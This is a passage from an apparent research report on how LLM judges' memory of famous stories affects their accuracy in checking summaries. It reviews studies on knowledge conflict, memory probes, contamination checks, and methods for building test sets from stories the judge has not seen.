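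Lee and colleagues studied question answering and note that their results may not carry over to summarisation. A script is also much stronger evidence than a one-word reference. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments that support this. When Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in a single passage, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues wrote fluent passages supporting a new answer, models followed the text 96% of the time. When Chen and colleagues supplied 50 to 100 passages, models gave the remembered answer less than 3.6% of the time. A judge's memory should therefore be less likely to override a whole script in which the doctor is consistently the murderer than one retrieved passage that mentions it.

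### True additions to a summary

The closest experiment on summaries uses news articles. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) built 1,336 test summaries from correct ones in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*. They gave 501 of them a true description that was not in the article, such as calling Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom", and gave 410 a false one, such as "a city in America". They added nothing to the other 425. The judge had to decide whether each summary was faithful to the article and whether it was factually correct.

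GPT-4o correctly labelled 94.9% of the summaries with false additions, but only 40.5% of those with true additions. The judge had each article in full and no long text to search, since the articles averaged about 450 words. It also mislabelled about half of the summaries without additions, so it was not simply lenient.

Qi and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's errors from a version of the test in which it reasoned step by step. In 19 of them, it found nothing wrong with the summary, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed the addition was faithful. In another 9, it labelled the addition as false rather than as true but unsupported. A judge that only had to say whether the summary was faithful would have got those 9 right, so the 40.5% probably understates how often GPT-4o would flag a true addition. The additions were short and harmless. In one case, GPT-4o wrote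 that calling Scotland a "home nation of the United Kingdom" was factual but irrelevant, and concluded that the summary was faithful.

A film script may leave out parts of the novel it adapts, as Jackson's Lord of the Rings films leave out Tom Bombadil. If a summary of the script makes a claim about him, a judge that remembers the novel may accept it, even though it should reject the claim because he isn't in the script.

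### When the judge remembers nothing

A judge that has never seen a plot still has general knowledge of how the world usually works. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested how such knowledge affects the way LLMs read short narratives. In one narrative, a woman's stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes her unusually cheerful, and her happiness improves her thinking. The job leads to happiness in the narrative, though common sense suggests otherwise.

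For part of the study, Yamin and colleagues built narratives from sentences on Wikipedia and other websites, then asked GPT-4o whether one event in a narrative caused another. Accuracy was 90.9% when the narrative agreed with the model's expectations and 52.1%, close to chance, when it conflicted with them. Asking the model to reason step by step raised accuracy in the conflicting cases only to 57.6%. Accuracy in those cases reached 93.2% when the model wrote out the whole chain of causes and the researchers read the answer from the chain.

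GPT-4o also tended to assume that a narrative tells causes before effects. It did worse on narratives that told effects first, and its accuracy fell further as they grew longer. One such narrative starts with a charity fundraiser, then explains that a wine tasting made it possible, and that an art exhibition had led to the tasting. Writing out the chain helped here too, but the benefit disappeared when the model could also see the narrative as it answered. Stories with flashbacks, and detective stories that open with the discovery of a body, often tell effects before causes.

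A judge can make these errors without having seen the story before, so using a new script doesn't prevent them. Genre conventions probably have a similar effect, although Yamin and colleagues tested only everyday causes and effects. For example, a judge might accept a claim that the detective solves the case when the script leaves it open, because fictional detectives usually do.

The formula's value of 0.5 for guessing is therefore too simple. A judge that guesses by convention will do better than chance on claims about conventional events and worse than chance on claims about twists. False claims in summaries are often plausible, like the claim in FABLES that Alex and Jack bond over shared experiences, so the judge may do especially badly on them. With sufficient evidence for 70% of claims, a judge whose accuracy when guessing is 0.3 instead of 0.5 loses 11.7 points instead of 8.1 when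 it moves to an unfamiliar story.

### Whether stronger models do better

Lee and colleagues found that swapped references had almost no effect on GPT-5, but *Task Matters* reports serious problems with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after GPT-5. In *Task Matters*, the researchers first established what each model believed, then gave it a passage that agreed with this belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believed that boulders from an asteroid impact had caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the absurd passage might attribute them to a dance party.

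When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on passages that matched its memory, the largest gap among the six models tested. When told to answer only from memory, it scored 89.2% with a matching passage, 33.7% with one that plausibly contradicted its memory and 71.8% with an absurd one.

*Task Matters* cites the fall to 33.7% as a sign that stronger models may be more biased judges. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5.2's error there was to follow the text when it should have ignored it, and a story judge is supposed to follow the text. The 31-point gap is better evidence for the concern. Neither result comes from testing GPT-5.2 as a judge. The judge in *Task Matters* was GPT-4o, tested on 50 examples. Its agreement with human annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In one example, a passage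 recommended treating toothache at home with motor oil. A response said that home treatment is possible, which was correct according to the passage, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. In *Task Matters*, contradictions had little effect when a model only had to copy the relevant sentence from the passage. Lee and colleagues' judges compared a candidate with a short reference, which is closer to copying than to interpreting a passage. A story judge has to both match details and interpret the story. Checking whether a party takes place at Victor's house or Helen's is mostly matching, while deciding whether two characters have grown close takes interpretation. This suggests that a strong judge would handle changed names and places well but have more trouble with changed motives and relationships, though neither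 study tested this.

Size alone does not seem to help. On SciQ with random swaps, Qwen-2.5-32B lost 49.3 points and the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B lost 42.3. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5 correctly labelled 40.9% of true additions with 14 billion parameters and 18.4% with 72 billion. A larger model may store more facts that can interfere with how it processes the text.

Training a model to reason before it answers looks more promising. On SciQ, the version of Qwen-3-30B trained this way lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. But the small Qwen-3-4B still lost 40.0 points with such training, and prompting GPT-4o to reason made its drop on SciQ larger. Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-5, also a reasoning model, are a clear exception to their conclusion that the weakness persists as models become more capable. Neither their study nor *Task Matters* tested a model released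 in 2026, so anyone choosing a judge now would need to test it with swapped answers, preferably using changed plot points instead of trivia.

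## Testing what the judge already remembers of a story

To predict whether memory will help or mislead its judge, the film company needs to know what the judge remembers. The usual way to find out is a closed-book test. A model has verbatim memory of a book if it can reproduce the wording, and plot memory if it can report what happens. It needs only plot memory to judge a claim such as "Sauron is pursuing Frodo" without the text. Many tests still check for verbatim memory because a program can score them by comparing text.

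### Five probes

*ANIMASK* had six models act out stories from partway through and compared the results with what the authors had written, so it needed stories that none of the models remembered. It used 20 English short stories published in magazines in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese short-drama scripts. The models were unlikely to have seen any of these, but *ANIMASK* still ran five memory tests, or probes, on every story with every model.

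| Probe | What the model gets | What a correct answer suggests | What the probe misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The first 300 words | The model connects the text with a work it knows | Whether it knows what happens later |
| Masked name | A 50-word passage with one character's name hidden | It has seen the passage, or knows who is in the scene | Plot knowledge that does not help with this passage |
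| Continuation | 60 words, to continue word for word | Verbatim memory | A plot learned from summaries and reviews |
| Ending | The title and a synopsis of the set-up | Plot memory of the outcome | Memory of earlier events |
| Title | The title, author and place of publication | It knows the story by name | Memory of the story under another title |

For the continuation probe, the researchers counted how many of the four-word sequences in the real continuation also appeared in the model's version, and measured the longest matching run.

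Five probes on 40 stories with six models give at least 1,200 results, so some correct answers will be lucky guesses. The researchers reviewed every flagged result by hand and concluded that none showed memory of the text. Some masked names were easy to guess, and the researchers replaced one story because any model could guess its names. The drama scripts repeat their scene headers at every scene, so a model can reproduce a header without having seen the script. Other flags came from faults in the service that ran the model, and these flags disappeared on a second run.

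Endings were harder to assess because a model can predict that a romance will end with the couple together without having read it. The researchers attributed such predictions to genre convention rather than memory and kept the scripts. That makes sense for a study of role play, but predictable endings matter more when testing a judge. A judge that expects a happy ending can accept a true claim about it without finding the scene, so its verdict on that claim is weak evidence of how well it reads.

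*ANIMASK* does not say how long a matching run must be to count as evidence, so anyone who copies the procedure has to set a threshold. One way is to run the same probes on text the model cannot have seen and use its scores as a baseline. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu et al., 2025) did this with books published in 2024. The models named the right book and author for 0.1% of passages and the right masked character for 1.5%, but their continuations scored 18.7 out of 100 on ChrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words. A ChrF++ score of 19 would therefore not be evidence of memory, whereas filling in 19% of masked names almost certainly would be.

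The company also has to probe the model that will judge the summaries, because testing only the summariser would not show what the judge remembers. In *ANIMASK*, the six models played the characters, while a seventh, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the results. The company should turn web search off during the probes, or they will measure what the model can look up.

### Plot questions from the title alone

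Plot questions are a better test than asking a model whether it knows a title, because it may say that it does when it doesn't. For *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (August 2026), researchers watched 61 popular films released between 1929 and 1963, including *His Girl Friday*, and wrote 779 four-choice questions. They gave three models only the title, the year and the question. Gemini Pro 3.1 answered 39.4% correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 40.7% and GPT 5.5 38.8%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

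These scores include lucky guesses. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × 0.25, so k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

For Gemini, k is (0.394 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 19%. The same calculation gives 21% for Claude and 18% for GPT. The paper also cites an earlier test on films in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.3% from the title and date, where guessing gives 50%. Corrected for guessing, that score is 33%, so the result depends a good deal on the films and the questions.

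Even the corrected figure may be too high, because it assumes that a model without memory can't do better than chance. One question asks which object the neighbours in a film repeatedly use to cope with the heat, and someone who has never seen the film might well pick hand fans from the options. To separate such guesses from memory, a tester can ask every question a second time without the title. Suppose a model scores 30% without the title and 39.4% with it. The title then helped with about (0.394 − 0.30) / 0.70, or 13%, of the questions that the model could not answer without it. The researchers ran some models without the title, and these scored 20% to 27%, but only after the researchers had removed 151 questions that models tended to answer from the title.

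The removed questions give some idea of what the models knew. They included 39% of the questions about how a film represents gender and social groups, 21% of the plot questions and 13% of the questions about settings. The first group had only 36 questions, but the pattern is plausible because people who write about films online discuss themes more than settings. A judge is therefore more likely to remember what a famous film is about than where a particular conversation takes place.

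The formula in the previous section used an invented value for m, the chance that the judge remembers the relevant part of the plot. An estimate like this can replace it. With m at 0.6 and sufficient evidence for 70% of claims, the judge's accuracy fell by 8.1 points when it moved to an unfamiliar story. With m at 0.19, it falls by 2.6 points. The value of m could be much higher for a recent blockbuster than for a film from 1935, so the company would need to measure it on the films it uses for comparison.

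### Why three models scored zero

Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025), in *CLIPPER*, ran a test closer to a judge's work and got a very different result. They had Claude write minimal pairs of claims about 479 public-domain books, including *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. On a test set of about 500 pairs, three small models reached pair accuracies of 33%, 36% and 51% when given the book, but all scored 0% when given only the title and author. Pham and colleagues concluded that any memorisation of the books did not affect the models' performance.

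One likely reason for the difference from the film study is model size. The three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and smaller models remember less. In *OWL*, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Pham and colleagues also used, filled in 8.5% of masked names in English, while the 405-billion-parameter version filled in 33.1%.

Minimal pairs also require more detailed memory than many multiple-choice questions. Using a simpler method that Pham and colleagues tried first, Claude wrote a claim about *Roger Ackroyd* that gives 8:50 pm as the time the victim was last seen alive. A model might know who the murderer is, one of the best-known solutions in detective fiction, and still accept a version of this claim with a different time.

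But poor memory alone does not explain a score of zero. If a judge has no memory of a book and answers "true" at random with probability p, it gets a pair right with probability p × (1 − p). That is 25% if p is 0.5, or about 125 of 500 pairs, and still 20% if p is 0.72. Such a judge would get none right only if it gave the same answer almost every time. The three models therefore probably answered "false" to everything, answered "true" to everything, or gave no answer. Pham and colleagues do not report which.

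A fixed answer makes the result hard to interpret. A model that used its memory when it could, and otherwise answered "false", would have a pair accuracy equal to the share of pairs it remembered. Zero could mean that the models remembered none of the pairs, or that they didn't use what they remembered because the prompt required a text that was missing. Another test by Pham and colleagues, which removed the title and author too, suggests that the prompt mattered. Llama scored 20% and Qwen 22%, while the third model stayed at zero. Removing information can't have improved the models' memory, so it must have changed how they answered.

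A tester can avoid this problem by showing the judge both claims in a pair and asking which is true, then asking again with the order reversed. Guessing then scores 50% on average, and a bias toward answering "false" no longer affects the score.

Pham and colleagues conclude more than their test supports, because a judge that fails a closed-book test can still benefit from memory when it has part of the text.

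### Memory varies by book, language and model

*OWL* shows how much the result of a memory test can depend on the probe. Srivastava and colleagues used passages from 20 English novels, most of them very well known, in the original, in published translations and in new machine translations. The machine translations were into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they could find no published translation of any of the books. GPT-4o's scores were as follows.

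| Version of the passage | Named the book and author | Filled in the masked name |
|---|---|---|
| English original | 92.3% | 38.6% |
| Published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations | 83.4% | 19.7% |
| New machine translations into six languages | 69.4% | 6.3% |

GPT-4o recognised most passages even in languages in which it had probably never seen the book. From the masked-name probe alone, it would have seemed to know little about these versions. A company that receives a Yoruba script of a famous English novel therefore can't assume that its judge doesn't know the story.

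Recognition depends heavily on names. When Srivastava and colleagues hid the character's name, the average score across all models on English passages fell from 63.8% to 33.6%. Shuffling the words had a much smaller effect. A model may identify a book from a name and a few typical words, so a correct answer does not show that it knows the scene. Some wrong answers named J.K. Rowling but the wrong Harry Potter book, and a tester should count such near misses as a sign of memory.

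Longer passages make the probes more sensitive. The models filled in about 9% of masked names in the shortest English passages and 33% in the longest. The 50-word passages in *ANIMASK* are fairly short, so longer ones might have revealed memory that its probe missed.

Verbatim memory varies even more from book to book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 14 models on 200 books. At points a few characters apart throughout each book, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would produce all 50 only 0.5% of the time, so even a small probability for the whole passage is strong evidence that the model memorized it.

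Llama 3.1 70B was trained on both the first Harry Potter book and *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. Passages it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91% of the Harry Potter book but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*. For the same Harry Potter book, the figure was 25% for Llama 1 65B, an older model, and 0.4% for Pythia 12B, although both had also trained on it. A book's fame is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether a particular judge can recite it.

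On average, models remember famous books better than obscure ones. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.5 between how well a version of Llama 3.1 reproduced 32 books and how many ratings the books had on the book site Goodreads. They suggest that popular books have more copies online, which gives a model more chances to memorise them.

These tests can give false alarms. The extraction researchers also tried four books from 2025, which Llama 3.1 could not have seen. The model could still reproduce popular quotations and the copyright notice from one of the books, because the same wording appears in many other places. A tester should leave out title pages and epigraphs for the same reason that *ANIMASK* discounted scene headers.

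### Overlap checks

Some researchers test for memory by counting the n-grams (sequences of n words) that two texts share. Kim and Kim (2025) used such a check for *NEXUSSUM*, a system for summarising stories, on four datasets of novels, films and television episodes. They found less than 2% overlap on each and concluded that little test data had leaked and that their evaluation was unbiased.

A low figure may show that a model has not memorised the wording of a test set, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the model knows the plots. One of the four datasets, BookSum, consists largely of classic novels. A model could explain in its own words how Elizabeth Bennet comes to marry Mr Darcy without repeating any four-word sequence from *Pride and Prejudice* or from a reference summary. It could use that knowledge to judge a claim about the marriage. *Extracting memorized pieces* has the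 same limit as a test of a judge. A model that can recite only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* may still know the plot from reviews.

### Why the cutoff date is a poor guide

Using only stories published after the judge's knowledge cutoff would be easier than probing, but that date can be uncertain, as it was for GPT-OSS-120B. For Llama 3.1, Ma and colleagues give December 2023, while the extraction study gives July 2024. Meta released the model in July 2024, which may explain the later date.

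A story's date can also be misleading. Ma and colleagues labelled five of their books "post-cutoff" because Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books, had added them after December 2023. The books were older, and one had thousands of ratings on Goodreads. The models reproduced little of the books' wording, so the texts were probably not in the training data. But a model could have learned the popular book's plot from readers' reviews.

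Films raise this problem often. Some are adapted from well-known novels, and remakes may follow an earlier film closely. Early drafts of a script sometimes circulate online before the film comes out, so the judge may remember events that were cut from the final version. A sequel usually has a new plot but keeps characters from the previous film, so a judge might accept a claim that two of them are married because they were married in that film.

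A story's date is still useful for choosing candidates, as in *ANIMASK*, which started with new and unpublished stories and then tested them.

### When the probes find nothing

A failed probe does not show that a model has no memory of a story. *Sandman Slim* was in the training data, but the model could reproduce almost none of it in the continuation probe. The extraction researchers describe their results as a lower bound on what the models have memorised. When they gave Llama 3.1 70B up to 800 tokens of a book instead of 50, it reproduced passages that it had not produced from shorter prompts.

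The training that turns a model into an assistant can hide verbatim memory. Ma and colleagues prompted two versions of Llama 3.1 70B with 500-token passages from books and compared the next 30 tokens each version produced with the original text. The base version, which had learned only to predict text, typically reproduced *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* exactly. The version trained to follow instructions reproduced almost nothing from any of the nine books in this test. Ma and colleagues then trained that version briefly on 500 passages from other books, and its continuations of *Alice* became about 90% similar to the original. The model must therefore have retained the text of *Alice* even when it did not reproduce it.

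An LLM judge is nearly always a model that follows instructions, so the continuation probe is a weak test for it. Plot questions are more useful, but a short list can miss a lot of what the judge remembers. If the company asks 20 questions that are too specific to guess, a judge that could answer 14% of such questions would still get all 20 wrong about one time in twenty. With 100 questions, a judge that could answer 3% would get them all wrong about as often.

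## Building a test set of stories the judge has not seen

The film company can use memory probes to find out which stories its judge remembers. To measure the judge's accuracy on other stories, the company also needs claims about those stories with labels it can trust. Such labels are hard to get, because the stories that are easiest to get labelled are the ones many people have read, and people also discuss those stories online.

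### New novels and their readers

Karpinska and colleagues looked for people who had already read new books. Their dataset, NoCha, covers 67 books averaging 127,000 tokens, including 63 published in 2023 or 2024 and four classics. Eighteen freelancers and five volunteers picked books they had read and wrote 1,001 minimal pairs, with a short explanation of each. A novel takes at least 8 to 10 hours to read, so paying people to read all 67 at $18 an hour, the study's lowest rate, would have cost about $10,000 before anyone wrote a claim.

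The collection cost $3,330, or $3.33 per pair, not counting the time of two researchers who each spent about 160 hours checking claims and going back to the writers with questions. Their work came to 19 minutes per pair, while a writer needed only 6 to 10 minutes to produce one. A company that copies the method should therefore budget mainly for checking. It will also need many books, because writers found it much harder to think of good pairs after the first 10 to 15 for a book.

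To measure human accuracy, Karpinska and colleagues asked new readers of six of the books to label 152 claims. They agreed with the original labels on 148, or 97.4%. This is accuracy on single claims, so it can't be compared with a judge's pair accuracy. For pairs, the paper gives 72 out of 76, or 94.7%, but it describes only two disputed pairs, which would make the number correct 74. One dispute was over whether a couple had been engaged for two years or three, a detail the book mentions once. The other concerned *The Great Gatsby*, where the writer of the claims had confused the book with a film of it. Human labellers can also remember the wrong version of a story, which is another reason to prefer new books that nobody has adapted yet.

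Karpinska and colleagues have released only a sample of NoCha, based on classics, partly because of copyright and partly to keep the rest out of training data. Outsiders can't check the unreleased labels or run their own judge on those claims, so they have to ask the team to test a model. Copyright probably also explains why two Gemini models refused to process about half of the claims. Refusals and limits on input length left only 354 pairs that all six commercial models had answered.

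### Why both answers must be right

An example pair on the NoCha website comes from *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery by Robert Jackson Bennett. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, cannot work out what type of portal a key from Rona's wooden chest opens. The false claim is that she uses her skills and succeeds. She fails because the "key" is really a cure for poisoning.

Karpinska and colleagues describe a model that marked the true claim as false, with the explanation that the key was not found in Rona's chest. Its explanation for the false claim did not dispute that the key was found there. Scoring the claims separately would have given the model half marks despite its misreading of the story, whereas pair accuracy gives it zero.

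Pair accuracy reduces the effect of lucky guesses but doesn't remove it. Suppose a judge can work out both labels in 40% of pairs and guesses at random on each claim in the rest. It will label about 70% of claims correctly (40% plus half of 60%) and about 55% of pairs (40% plus a quarter of 60%), so luck adds 30 points to the first score and 15 to the second. GPT-4o labelled 76.7% of NoCha's claims correctly but only 55.8% of its pairs. If its two answers in each pair had been unrelated, it would have got about 59% of pairs right, so it was no more likely to label a claim correctly when it had labelled the other one correctly.

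The example also shows how hard it is to write a claim that no one could dispute. The true version mentions the type of portal the key opens, but the key doesn't open any portal. A strict judge that reads carefully could reject the claim for that reason and get the pair wrong.

### Unpublished stories and their authors

For *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited nine writers, who supplied 25 short stories they had never put online, so there was no online discussion of them. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarised the stories, though Claude refused two because of their content. The writers then assessed the summaries of their own stories.

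Authors can rate summaries of their own stories quickly because they already know the story. They needed 5 to 10 minutes to rate a story's summaries, while the researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes to read a story and review its summaries. The film company can do the same by asking the writer of an unproduced series to check a one-page summary of it.

The researchers also measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text (1 would be perfect prediction). Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 1.3 on the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* and between 9.2 and 21.6 on the new stories. This suggests that the small Llama model had not memorised the stories' wording, but the researchers could not run the same test on GPT-4 or Claude. The stories had never been online, which is better evidence that the models had not seen them. The researchers also asked the model companies not to train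 on the stories. The film company would have to do the same, or models might learn its scripts after the first test.

Authors may judge a summary by what they meant instead of what they wrote. One writer meant "The cold settled into me" to show that the narrator dies on a summit. The summary said the narrator decides to stay there, and the writer marked this as an error, but another reader might have accepted it. A second reader should confirm labels like this, because the judge has only the text.

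LLM judges did badly on these stories. The writers gave full marks for faithfulness to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. The claim-by-claim method from FABLES gave all three models the same average score, 0.99. Llama's score can't be right, because the writers marked 62 faithfulness errors in its summaries, about 2.5 in each. A summary with that many errors would need well over 100 claims to score 0.99, but Llama's averaged only 499 words. However, Subbiah and colleagues did not run the same judges on familiar stories, so the result does not show how much of the problem came from unfamiliarity.

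### Little-read stories, labelled several times

Few writers have good finished stories that they haven't published. Subbiah and colleagues instead built STORYSUMM from 32 short stories on Reddit, with three model-written summaries of each. According to Epoch AI, the reading test Fiction.liveBench has 36 questions about 30 stories from a website where writers share their work. Such stories are public, so a model may have trained on their text even if nobody has summarised them.

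The Reddit stories average only 767 words, which made it affordable to label the summaries in three ways:

- Three freelancers, paid $100 each, labelled every sentence of all 96 summaries. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them flagged the same sentence.
- Three of the researchers labelled whole summaries and discussed their disagreements until they reached a verdict. This took about ten hours.
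- GPT-4 listed possible errors, and three new freelancers decided whether each one was real before labelling the summary.

The freelancers in the first group missed errors even though they agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85. Such agreement therefore doesn't prove that the labels are right, though researchers often treat it as proof. The freelancers flagged 35 summaries and passed 61. The scores in the paper imply that the researchers flagged 19 of those 61, and that the group with GPT-4's suggestions flagged 36. The researchers also missed 11 of the 35 that the first group had flagged. These counts imply that the researchers called 55% of all the summaries faithful, but the paper elsewhere gives 45%.

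Some of the extra flags were wrong. For one story, all three errors that GPT-4 suggested were false alarms, but the freelancers accepted one of them. Subbiah and colleagues therefore reviewed the three sets of labels by hand and merged them. They found that no automatic measure had a balanced accuracy above 70% on this dataset.

If the labels miss errors, a judge that correctly flags them is scored as wrong. The company could have someone reread the story whenever the judge and the label disagree. It should also recheck some cases where they agree, because correcting only the disagreements can raise the judge's score but never lower it.

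### Changing the names in famous stories

∞Bench, a collection of reading tests, includes novels with the main names replaced. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from these novels, it recognised the originals and identified the changed names. They don't report how often, but the finding fits *OWL*, in which models still recognised a third of English passages after the researchers hid the character's name.

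Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, collected reader reviews of 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025, after the knowledge cutoffs of the models they tested. For later models, which may know these books, they prepared similarly disguised summaries, with the names of characters and places replaced. They expect this to reduce the problem considerably, but they did not test whether models could still recognise the books.

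A summary may be easier to recognise than an excerpt because it contains the whole plot. Changing the names will not disguise a story in which an orphan learns at eleven that he is a wizard and leaves for a school of magic. A judge that recognises the book can still use what it remembers of the events. Changing the events as well would create a knowledge conflict between the text and the judge's memory, which is worth testing but differs from giving the judge an unfamiliar story.

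The company could still use the 600 titles to find books. It would need new labels, because the existing ones are readers' ratings of quality. It would also have to buy the books, because Yang and Jin could release only summaries for copyright reasons.

### Removing what models remember

In *SAGASCALE*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept famous novels but removed the questions that models could answer from memory. They chose 103 novels, each with an informative page on Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike. DeepSeek-R1 wrote questions from these pages and from passages of the novels. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked the answers, and another step removed questions that seemed too obscure to interest anyone. Finally, four models tried to answer without the book, and the researchers dropped every question that any of them got right. Of 11,584 questions, 1,124 remained.

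This takes very little human work, but the filter is imperfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the four models, so it had already failed every remaining question once. When Du and colleagues tested it again without the books, it answered 10.4% correctly. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model does not know the answer.

The filter can also concentrate mistakes. If the stored answer to a question is wrong, a model that knows the right answer will seem to get it wrong, and the filter will keep the question. In a sample of 100 remaining questions, five were not fully correct. At that rate, about 56 of the remaining questions would be faulty, which is only 0.5% of the original 11,584.

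For a judge of summaries, the bigger problem is that the filter tends to remove questions about the main events. Models remember these best in famous novels, and summaries mostly describe them. The remaining questions will tend to concern details that a one-page summary would leave out. Even after filtering, the judge's memory of the rest of the plot may help it find or interpret the evidence.

The filter would work even less well on true-or-false claims. If four models guess independently, all four will get a claim wrong only one time in 16, so the filter would throw out 94% of good claims. With minimal pairs, it would still throw out 68%. The company would have to ask each model several times and remove only the pairs that a model consistently gets right.

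### Choosing a method

*Too Long, Didn't Model*, by Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, says that existing tests based on novels are small because labelling long texts by hand is expensive. The two larger collections below avoided that expense, but neither has faithfulness labels.

| Stories | Dataset | Size | Reported labour | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New novels | NoCha, by Karpinska and colleagues | 67 books, 1,001 pairs | $3,330 and about 320 researcher hours | True and false claims |
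| Unpublished stories | *Reading Subtext*, by Subbiah and colleagues | 25 stories, 73 summaries | 5–10 minutes of the author's time per story | Ratings and marked errors |
| Little-read stories | STORYSUMM, by Subbiah and colleagues | 32 stories, 96 summaries | $300 for the first set of labels | Faithful or unfaithful |
| New novels, names replaced in summaries | LongStoryEval, by Yang and Jin | 600 books | Used existing reviews | Quality ratings |
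| Famous novels, remembered questions removed | SagaScale, by Du and colleagues | 103 books, 1,124 questions | Mostly automatic | Questions and answers |

The film company's own unproduced scripts are the best choice, because they are what the judge will have to read and their writers can label them cheaply. New novels are a good supplement if the company has too few scripts. Short stories are less suitable as a main test, since a judge that handles a 767-word story well may make errors on a series of over 100,000 tokens.

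### Writing the false claims

The company can collect false claims from real summaries or have people write false claims. Real errors are the better test but take longer to find, especially if the summaries are good.

NoCha required false claims that contain some truth but are indisputably false as a whole. Writers were told not to swap in random names, because that does not make a claim hard to check. Claims about a book in a series had to be checkable from that book alone. Readers examined a sample of 121 pairs and decided that 12% could be settled from one or two sentences and 40% from a longer passage, while 48% needed evidence from across the book. A test set made up mostly of pairs that one or two sentences can settle would measure a judge's ability to find those sentences more than its understanding of the story.

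The errors that authors marked in *Reading Subtext* suggest what to falsify. Of 104 faithfulness errors, 39 were about what a character did, 23 about feelings, 18 about who a character is or what they are like, 15 about causes and 9 about the setting. Llama, the weakest model, made 28 of the 39 errors about actions. GPT-4 and Claude together made 42 errors, 24 of them about feelings or causes. If the company's summaries come from a strong model, the false claims in its test set should often be about why characters act and how they feel.

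A minimal pair works best when the story contradicts the false claim, but the test set also needs errors that the story neither supports nor contradicts. One STORYSUMM summary says Jane forces Margot to throw some AirTags out of a car window, when Jane throws them herself. Another summary says a beam of light abducts a man from his car, but the story never puts him in a car. No sentence contradicts this, so a judge has to notice that the support is missing.

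The test set also needs recent examples. In STORYSUMM, 9 of the 15 unfaithful summaries by older models contained an error that all three freelancers caught, compared with 5 of the 20 by newer models. False claims based on older summarisers' mistakes may therefore be too easy to catch. Models can help write new false claims, and about 30% of NoCha's pairs include a model-written claim. However, Karpinska and colleagues warn that model-written tests may contain errors or be easier for models from the same family, so the judge should not write its own test.

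A judge can guess whether some claims are true without reading the story. To check for this, the company can show the judge both claims in a pair, without the title or text, and ask which is true. On a famous story the same procedure tests for memory, but on an unfamiliar one it can only detect guessing. With 100 pairs, chance alone will nearly always give between 40 and 60 correct answers. A score of 70 would mean that the judge can guess many answers from the wording or from genre conventions. A score of 30 would mean that the false claims are usually the more conventional ones, so a judge that guesses would score lower on the test set than it should. In both cases the company should rewrite some pairs.

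### How a test set ages

The newest book in NoCha came out on 1 June 2024. Whether the 2024 books are new to GPT-OSS-120B depends on whether one uses its declared or its measured cutoff. The training data of judges released in 2026 may well cover most of the books in the dataset.

Reviews can also reveal a book's plot before its publication date. Some of NoCha's writers had received advance copies, and people who get these often post reviews before a book comes out. It is therefore safer to use books published at least several months after the judge's cutoff. After publication, a popular book gathers more reviews, and perhaps a sequel or a film. NoCha includes both *Divine Rivals* and its sequel, *Ruthless Vows*, and a review of the sequel may well retell the first book's plot. If the test set itself is published, later models may learn its answers as well as the plots.

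The remedy is to keep adding stories. The NoCha team added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024, according to its leaderboard page. For current judges, newer material could come from sources like the 2026 magazine stories and unpublished scripts in *ANIMASK*, although a factuality test would need its own claims and labels.

New pairs may differ from old ones in difficulty. When Karpinska and colleagues began collecting more claims, they put more emphasis on reasoning over long stretches of text and kept only their best writers. A judge could therefore score lower on the new books even if memory had never helped it on the old ones. One way to check is to test both sets on an older model whose training cutoff precedes them. If its accuracy falls as much as the new judge's, the drop is probably due to harder claims.

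Small additions also give imprecise results. With 164 pairs and a pair accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, and somewhat more because pairs from the same book tend to be similar. The company would need about 390 pairs from old stories and 390 from new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between them. At NoCha's rates, 390 pairs would cost $1,300 and take about 125 hours to check.

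The company should record when each story first became public and which models it has probed for memory of that story. It should repeat the probes whenever it changes its judge. If a new judge can recall one of the stories, the company can move that story to a group of familiar stories and compare the judge's accuracy on that group with its accuracy on the unfamiliar ones.

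## Measuring how much accuracy is lost on new stories

Once the film company has a group of stories the judge remembers and a group it doesn't, it can compare the judge's accuracy on the two. The difference will include any effect of memory, along with the effects of every other difference between the groups. Old classics and new books differ in genre, length and style, and people may write harder claims about one group than the other.

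### Why classics are a poor baseline

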